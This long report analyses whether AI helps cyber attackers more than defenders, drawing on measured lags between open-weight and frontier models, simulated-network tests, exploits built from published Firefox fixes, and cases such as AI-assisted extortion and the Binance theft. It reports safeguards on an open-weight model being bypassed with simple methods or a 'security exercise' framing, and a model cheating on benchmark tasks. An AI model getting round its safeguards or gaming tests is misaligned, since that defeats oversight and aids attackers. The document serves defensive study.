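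Attackers ignore laws and procedures that bind defenders. They can use a new tool without waiting for approval, while a company has very little legal room to hack back at its attackers. Criminals benefit most from ignoring the law when their own government protects them. Those without such protection risk arrest, and because they must work in secret, they can't pool information as easily as defenders can.

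Attackers can also tolerate failure. AI models make mistakes, and Withers argues that these mistakes hurt defenders more, especially when attackers don't care about collateral damage. This advantage is smaller when a failed attempt would reveal an attacker's tools or identity.

Slow repair may be attackers' most important advantage, because AI does little to remove it. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* in September 2026. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's argument that attackers get a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or doesn't. Automated tools are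 good at problems with such signals. Defenders often have no comparable way to tell whether an action has worked, and they act on live systems that people are using. A bad repair can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

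This is an experienced official's judgement, not a measurement, and it applies to some defensive work more than others. A developer who searches unreleased code for flaws gets much the same clear feedback as an attacker and puts no live system at risk. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats, and the NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. His argument is strongest for the last stage of a repair, when an organisation has to install someone else's fix on machines it has to keep running.

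### A flaw that is quick to find and slow to repair

An example with invented numbers shows how much that last stage matters. Suppose AI makes finding and fixing a flaw ten times as fast, but a typical user still takes 30 days to install the fix. A skilled attacker can find the flaw independently, while a less skilled one learns of it only when the developer publishes the fix, and then needs time to work out an attack.

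| Event | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker finds the flaw | Day 60 | Day 6 |
| Developer finds the flaw | Day 70 | Day 7 |
| Developer publishes a fix | Day 90 | Day 9 |
| Less skilled attacker is ready | Day 110 | Day 11 |
| User installs the fix | Day 120 | Day 39 |
| **User exposed to skilled attacker** | **60 days** | **33 days** |
| **User exposed to less skilled attacker** | **10 days** | **28 days** |

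The user is exposed to the skilled attacker for about half as long as before, but to the less skilled attacker for nearly three times as long. Most small actors are in the less skilled group, so AI could make users safer from states but more exposed to small actors. If AI also cut installation to three days, exposure would fall to six days for the skilled attacker and one day for the less skilled one.

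More flaws would also be open at once. If people used to find 10 such flaws a year and now find 100, the skilled attacker would have about nine to choose from at any moment, up from between one and two, even though each stays open for less time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out this effect because it assumes a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it.

Installation time could fall below 30 days. Lohn thinks many organisations install fixes much more slowly than they need to, and that AI could help. If an organisation is short of staff, reliable AI agents could work through the backlog. If it fears that a fix will break something else, the AI would need an expert's understanding of how its systems work together. Some systems can also install fixes without restarting, which removes one reason to wait. But flaws in hardware are often hard to fix at all.

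### The transition and the long run

The most dangerous period is probably when AI can find old flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Software now in use contains weaknesses that have built up over many years. The NCSC, in *Cyber chief* (November 2026), blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover these weaknesses. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to find the money, test the fix and choose a time to install it.

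In the long run, developers can use the same AI tools before they release a program. A flaw they remove at that stage never reaches users, so nobody has to install a fix. This is the best reason to expect defenders to gain eventually. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

New flaws may also appear faster because AI lets people write much more software. Lohn warns that if a few AI systems write a growing share of the world's code, the same mistake could turn up in many programs. Even if new software becomes very secure, some organisations will keep using old equipment that nobody maintains. An attacker targeting a particular company might find it well protected, but one who will accept any victim could look for organisations that have fallen behind.

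If software flaws are running out, each new generation of AI models should find fewer serious ones in a program that earlier models have searched and its developers have repaired. If Withers is right that flaws are effectively inexhaustible, each generation should keep finding plenty. According to Martin, by September 2026 software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. The high rate of fixes shows that there were many flaws to find, but not how many remain.

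### Why biology may be different

Corsi and colleagues point out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but their reasoning suggests that, in the long run, defenders could fare worse in biology than in software.

When a defender finds a flaw in a program, the developer can usually see what to change, and copying the corrected program costs almost nothing. Discovering that a pathogen could infect people doesn't protect anyone until scientists develop and test a vaccine or drug, factories make it, and health workers give it to millions of people. In biology, the equivalent of the 30-day installation could take months or years, and AI can shorten only parts of it.

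Defenders also cannot prepare a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen. Defending against one disease at a time may therefore be more like missile defence than building a wall. If health services fail to contain one outbreak in ten, ten times as many outbreaks will mean ten times as many failures, even if the services grow in proportion. Masks and clean air are closer to a wall, because they can protect against many airborne pathogens before anyone has identified them.

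Attackers also face problems in biology. They lack the clear signal of success that Chismon describes. A hacker may learn within seconds whether an attack has worked, but someone designing a new pathogen has to run slow physical tests, which Montague considers the hardest step. Failure is also worse for the attacker than in hacking, because it uses up materials and can infect them. AI may therefore take longer to help attackers in biology than in cyberspace, but once it does, defenders will probably need much longer to catch up.

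## How quickly do dangerous capabilities reach small actors?

The lag between a frontier model first showing an ability and open-weight models matching it mostly determines how long early access to a new model protects defenders from small actors. Most measurements from 2026 put this lag at four to ten months. Once an ability has spread, the cost of using it falls more than tenfold a year.

### Who gains when AI becomes cheaper

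AI models get cheaper to train because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that such savings have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the richest developers move further ahead.

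Pilz and colleagues imagine a new "Capability X". Companies that spend huge sums on training reach it first, then firms with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By the time individuals can train a model with Capability X, the big companies have something better. That may help defenders, but in some fields a better model won't be enough. They give the example of a very capable protein-predicting model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

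Their figures also give a rough idea of how long an individual would have to wait to afford a given model. Performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a given model about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $175,000 in five years and $300 in ten. These dates are only illustrative because the rates come from older work on images, but the wait would still be years.

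Small actors don't have to wait that long. The calculation assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves, but Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that people can also use models others have published. Their wait therefore depends mostly on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

Once the weights are public, the remaining cost is running the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

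### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

This test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results to allow for chance, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was also about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

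A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing it. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. It had been growing on both kinds since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model.

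Many open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so Epoch AI separately estimated the lag for models that fit on one top gaming chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090. The chip cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model with roughly 40 billion weights. Epoch fitted trend lines to the scores of the best models that fit on one gaming chip and the best models of any size, and found an average lag of 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a set of hard science questions in December 2024, and a model from the South Korean company LG that fits on the gaming chip scored 74% in July 2025. The data stop in August 2025. Epoch also warns that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

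### Tests of hacking ability

An open-weight model could be close to the frontier in mathematics and far behind in hacking, or the reverse. The most detailed comparison for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well.

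The evaluation gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. Of these, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years' experience, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 called for an expert with more than ten. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

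The institute also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One simulates a company with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model that came out seven months before it and was not at the frontier even then. The institute treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has only a few networks. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

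Across both kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate rests on only two models, so the drop is weak evidence of a lasting trend. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

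The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Almost any attacker could afford these prices, so the limit on small actors here is the models' ability.

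AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Open-weight developers were also improving quickly. Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. On the same 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But on a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never built an attack that gave full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

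### Why benchmarks can flatter open models

How far behind GLM-5.2 looks depends heavily on the benchmark. CAISI compared it with Mythos Preview:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix problems in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| ExploitBench (public) | Build working attacks on known flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |
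| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 seems to have caught up on the science questions, but a benchmark is of little use for comparing strong models when they all score above 90%. The wide gap on ExploitBench, which is also public, shows that an old or easy test can hide a real difference even if nobody has trained a model for that test.

Developers can also train models for public tests, either on purpose or by leaving the test questions in the training data. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and thinks open-weight developers may tune more aggressively to public ones. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI tested it on its own programming benchmark and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

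A model can also get the right answer by cheating. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had done so on some tasks, as Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Even when a model doesn't cheat, its score can be misread. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the technology company noze, the CyberGym benchmark does not measure the ability to find flaws, though people often describe it that way. In the work that introduced CyberGym, people checked 759 program crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws.

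Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of them, which a determined attacker might do. Researchers with private benchmarks often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. The four-month estimate is probably too short, but the eight-to-ten-month estimate may be somewhat too long because of these errors.

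### From April 2026 to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview makes it possible to test these estimates. Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Five months later, the company's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Adding each measured lag to April gives a forecast of when that ability would spread:

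| Estimate | Lag | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4–6 months | August–October 2026 |
| Open weights, hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months | August–November 2026 |
| Open weights, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | December 2026–February 2027 |
| One gaming chip (Epoch AI) | 6–12 months | October 2026–April 2027 |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, two weeks after announcing the model (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The weights came out between four and five months after Mythos Preview.

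By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 had matched the frontier of August at finding software flaws but not at turning them into working attacks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) lists its scores beside those of Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. On CyberGym, which Z.ai presents as a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

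The forecast, however, was about matching Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI may have used different set-ups, but their scores for the same model probably differ by only a few points, since Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 24.4% and CAISI gave it 21.4%. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks in Anthropic's own tests.

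Both companies had reason to emphasise the model's strength, since Z.ai was promoting it and Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting such models. A source with less at stake, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 a little further behind closed models. It reports that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, it matched the closed models of about February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

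AISI's forecast of August to November was therefore fairly accurate. By August, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, although it may have been weaker at hacking overall. The forecast from private benchmarks looks too slow for this ability.

GLM-5.3 is too large to run on an ordinary home computer. Cornelißen reports that it needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, and the gaming chip in Epoch's estimate has 32. Seven of those chips would hold it and cost up to $17,500. That is more than the $10,000 RAND allows its lone skilled attacker, but a criminal group could afford it. An attacker could also rent a large enough machine for a few hours. For the gaming-chip forecast to come true, someone would have to fit GLM-5.3's ability into a much smaller model by April 2027.

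### What distillation adds

Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, is one way to make such a model. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using its large R1 model to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen small enough for a gaming chip. The distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's collected figures. Alibaba's standard Qwen model of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. The distilled model's score equalled that of o1-mini, a closed OpenAI model from September 2024.

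This is a large gain with no increase in model size, but it was measured on only one science benchmark. An Alibaba preview model of the same size had already scored 56% in November 2024, so developers may have been able to achieve much of the gain without copying R1.

Distillation shortens the lag because a follower can train its model on a better model's answers without first working out how to produce them. But the follower needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough access to the better one to collect its answers. When Anthropic let only selected companies use Mythos Preview, it made both copying and misuse harder. A distilled model may also do well on tasks like those it was trained on and badly on others, which is another reason benchmarks can overstate its ability.

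Preventing distillation would probably lengthen the lag, but followers have other ways to improve. Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score in two months with GLM-5.3, which it built on the same underlying model as GLM-5.2. It attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and to artificial environments for that practice. If this account is complete, Z.ai did not distil a rival's model or train a new one from scratch.

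### When cheap models catch up

Whether cheap models stay behind the frontier depends on what is being measured, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer, whose spending stays the same. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If both start with compute C₀, then after t years the frontier developer has the equivalent of bᵗC₀ of today's compute and the meek developer has aᵗC₀, where b is larger than a. The ratio between the two grows forever.

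If performance has an upper limit, the performance gap shrinks to zero as both models approach that limit. If performance has no limit, the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. That is extremely slow, since squaring the compute adds only a fixed amount to log(log C). The frontier therefore keeps its lead on most measures without a limit.

Two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of separate steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose also that a cheap model at first makes a mistake on 1 step in 100 and a frontier model on 1 in 1,000, and that some years later the rates are 1 in 1,000 for the cheap model and 1 in 100,000 for the frontier model.

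| Measure | Cheap model, now | Frontier model, now | Cheap model, later | Frontier model, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Length of task it completes half the time | 69 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps | 69,314 steps |

The frontier model's lead in success rate on the 10-step task falls from nearly nine percentage points to one, even as its lead in the length of task it can complete grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. An attacker whose plan takes ten steps would therefore gain almost nothing by using the frontier model instead of the weaker one, however much longer the frontier model's tasks become. Similarly, the best chess programs keep improving, but a program on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

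Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous abilities. Some, like the grid-hacking ability in Toner's example, do most of their harm once a model passes a fixed threshold. Cheap models will eventually pass such thresholds, so limiting access to compute delays the danger without removing it. Other abilities, such as hitting many targets or adapting an attack to active defenders, have no obvious limit or depend on being better than an opponent. Defenders with frontier models may keep their advantage against these abilities.

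The mathematics describes the long run and gives no dates. Fogelson and colleagues note that even a gap that eventually closes usually widens first, and that frontier companies can slow their followers by keeping new methods secret. The meek developers in their analysis also train their own models, while most small actors only download them. The lag is now measured in months because a few well-funded companies publish models close to the frontier. If those companies stopped, small actors would have to rely on stolen weights or wait for training to become cheap enough, which could take years.

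## What does the evidence from cyberattacks show?

Since the end of August 2026, anyone with a suitable machine has been able to run an open-weight model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks. If such models make small actors much more dangerous, the change should appear in tests, in individual attacks and eventually in the total number of attacks. So far the change is largest in tests. AI-assisted attacks became more common in the autumn of 2026, but the ones British officials have studied used familiar weaknesses. The FBI blames North Korea for the most costly theft of the period.

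### Tests on simulated networks

In 2024 the best models could barely complete hacking tasks meant for beginners, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on tasks meant for experts, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder network.

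| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, weakly defended | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Small company, weakly defended | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| Small company, weakly defended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Small company, weakly defended | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial site, weakly defended | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
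| Industrial site, weakly defended | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Research company, well defended | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Research company, well defended | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Ten attempts are too few to rank similar models, since two equally good ones could easily score 3 and 6 by chance. The overall pattern is much harder to explain by chance.

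AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is about a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved almost all of them.

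The weakly defended networks lacked defenders and alarms, and adding them could change the results a great deal. A model that succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But if defenders noticed half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out for good (an invented example), the chance of ever succeeding would be only 46%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

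Part of this objection does not apply to the research company's network. Its machines had automatic protection, its designers planted no way in, and the NCSC helped review its security. The models received a goal and no further help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

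But this network had no person or AI responding to the attack. AISI had to turn off one standard protection for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The test is good evidence that a model can get through strong automatic defences, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against an organisation whose staff would notice and respond.

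The user had to contribute little, so a small actor who can only name a target might now get a result that used to need a skilled team. However, AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, which OpenAI's ordinary customers can't do. Small actors would have to get round the safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of the same ability. At the lag AISI measured, that model would arrive in the first half of 2027. Safeguards would then matter much less. Fasano and colleagues got round those of GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

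### Attacks built from published fixes

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so an attacker can sometimes read a security fix before users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this. They imitated an unsophisticated attacker and gave the model only what was public when each version of Firefox came out.

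GLM-5.3 built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who opened the attacker's web page would have exposed files and saved passwords without clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no company hosting the model objected.

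The $1,000 is the cost of repeating an attack once everything is ready. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and a realistic set-up for running them. RAND's lone attacker, with $10,000, could afford the attacks but not the research. A real attacker might skip some of that research or buy the results from someone else, so the cost to a small actor probably lies between $1,000 and $100,000.

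The result also depends on the target. The researchers spent about as much attacking Google's Chrome browser, without success. Their attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on an additional, unpublished flaw, which they reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. They do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers overall.

Anthropic had earlier run a similar test with Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes. The Decoder quotes the company's conclusion that a lone operator can now turn "a month's worth of patches" into attacks in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. This slightly overstates the result, since fewer than half the fixes led to an attack, though an attacker needs only one that works on a flaw the victim has not yet patched.

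Most organisations take so long to fix critical flaws that attackers have time to exploit them. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security company Dream describes an attacker who had a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw became public and then aimed it at government customers. The same article cites Verizon's finding that the median company took 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024. The attacker Dream describes is a single case and may have been unusually fast, but even one who took a week would have found most companies still exposed.

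### Who has used AI in real attacks

Real cases show what happens when attackers target organisations, but only some become public. AI companies disclose misuse they catch on their own services, so their reports leave out attackers who run open-weight models privately.

The clearest case of one person using AI to do a team's work comes from Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. A criminal used the company's Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. Claude did much of the technical work and helped set the ransom demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. Some victims may have refused to pay, so the demands do not show how much they lost.

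Three months later Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few points. The group broke into a small number of its targets. AI saved labour in both cases, but it made more difference to the criminal, who had fewer people.

Neither attacker needed AI to discover a previously unknown flaw. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case in which a criminal used a frontier model to find such a flaw and attack with it. AI has therefore given at least one criminal an ability that few people had before, but we can't tell from one case how common this is, and a "criminal actor" can be one person or a large gang.

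Attackers have also started using free software that runs AI agents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Dream found such agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August. In October, attackers reportedly used a tool called Artex to break into the European Commission (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so investigators can't tell from the tool alone what kind of attacker was responsible.

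### The PHP flaws and the Binance theft

Two events in October 2026 drew much more attention than these cases, but neither is strong evidence that AI has made small actors more dangerous.

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Their notice, reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier, urged all users to update immediately. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026).

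Five days later, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reported successful attacks on servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass attack on real sites. This was a hard test for defenders, since the flaws affected much of the web and GLM-5.3 had been available for nearly two months. But five days is a short time, and publicity about the flaws led people to repair them quickly. A less publicised flaw in less well-known software might stay unrepaired for much longer.

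The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, was far more costly. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months and hijacked an AI tool.

But the tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The hackers might still have used AI in their preparations without leaving a trace. But if Segal is right, the theft is a warning about companies that give AI tools too much access and only weak evidence that AI helps attackers. It is even weaker evidence about small actors, who rarely have a government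 paying for months of preparation.

### Record repairs and a late rise in attacks

We need totals, not individual cases, to tell whether attacks are becoming more common, and for most of 2026 the totals looked reassuring. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Yet Martin reported that in September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

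There are several possible explanations for the quiet months, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Few people want to attack | Attacks stay rare even when capable tools are free |
| Attackers need time to learn and to build tools | Attacks rise some months after capable models appear, especially once someone makes them easy to use |
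| Investigators miss attacks, or AI's part in them | Later investigations find break-ins that date from the quiet months |
| Defences work | Attempts rise faster than successes, and the victims are mostly organisations without basic protection |

In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, affecting organisations in several sectors. It attributed the rise largely to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This fits the second explanation best. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quoted a security consultant who said that hackers were already discussing how to misuse GLM-5.2, but that their skill "has not caught up with the desire" to use AI on a large scale. Ready-made software supplies some of the missing skill. The rise also began soon after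 Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, though the timing alone doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 caused it.

A shortage of willing attackers now seems a poor explanation for the delay in ordinary crime, because plenty of people want money. It may still explain why attacks meant to kill or cause a blackout are so rare.

Poor detection probably didn't hide a large wave of attacks with the same tools. The NCSC finds these tools noisy and easy to spot, although it warns that future versions may not be. Better detection could exaggerate the rise in AI-assisted attacks, because investigators who learn to recognise Artex may record an attack as AI-assisted that they would once have filed as ordinary. Criminals who switch to AI also raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without necessarily raising the total. That may be why, at the beginning of November, officials still reported no rise in the exploitation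 of flaws to match the rise in discoveries.

There is good evidence that defences work where people use them. None of the attacks the NCSC describes relied on a new weakness, and it says basic good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So attackers using these tools were not exploiting the new flaws that AI has been uncovering. Perhaps developers fixed those flaws in time, or perhaps attackers did not need them because so many old weaknesses remained. If attackers did not need them, stronger basic protection would stop many attacks at first but would also give attackers more reason to look for new flaws.

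### What defenders have gained

Firefox is the best-documented example of defenders using the same models. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of possible flaws early in 2026, and Mozilla then built its own system for searching with AI. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as highly serious, and one of the flaws AI found was 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

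A few months earlier, AI-written reports of software flaws had mostly wasted developers' time, because they looked plausible but were often wrong. Better models helped, and so did making the AI demonstrate each flaw before a person looked at it. People still had to fix the flaws, and more than 100 contributed code, a number few software projects could match.

Mozilla's count of 271 flaws doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, because the company doesn't normally build an attack to check whether a flaw is usable, and an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over the browser. One of the more encouraging results was that a change in Firefox's design stopped the models every time they tried a route that earlier human researchers had used. Mozilla had made that change before it had these models, instead of repairing each flaw of that type separately.

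In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Six months later, the Epoch researchers successfully attacked six Firefox versions that Mozilla had released after repairing hundreds of flaws. This shows that such repairs are not enough while attackers can keep finding clues in new fixes, although there might have been far more ways in without the repairs. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week, but the attacks in the Epoch study took less than two days to build.

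Other defenders have found flaws on a larger scale. Companies and other defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai claims that its open-weight GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, Axios reports. The British government planned a four-week trial of AI for finding weaknesses in its own networks, then expanded it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical.

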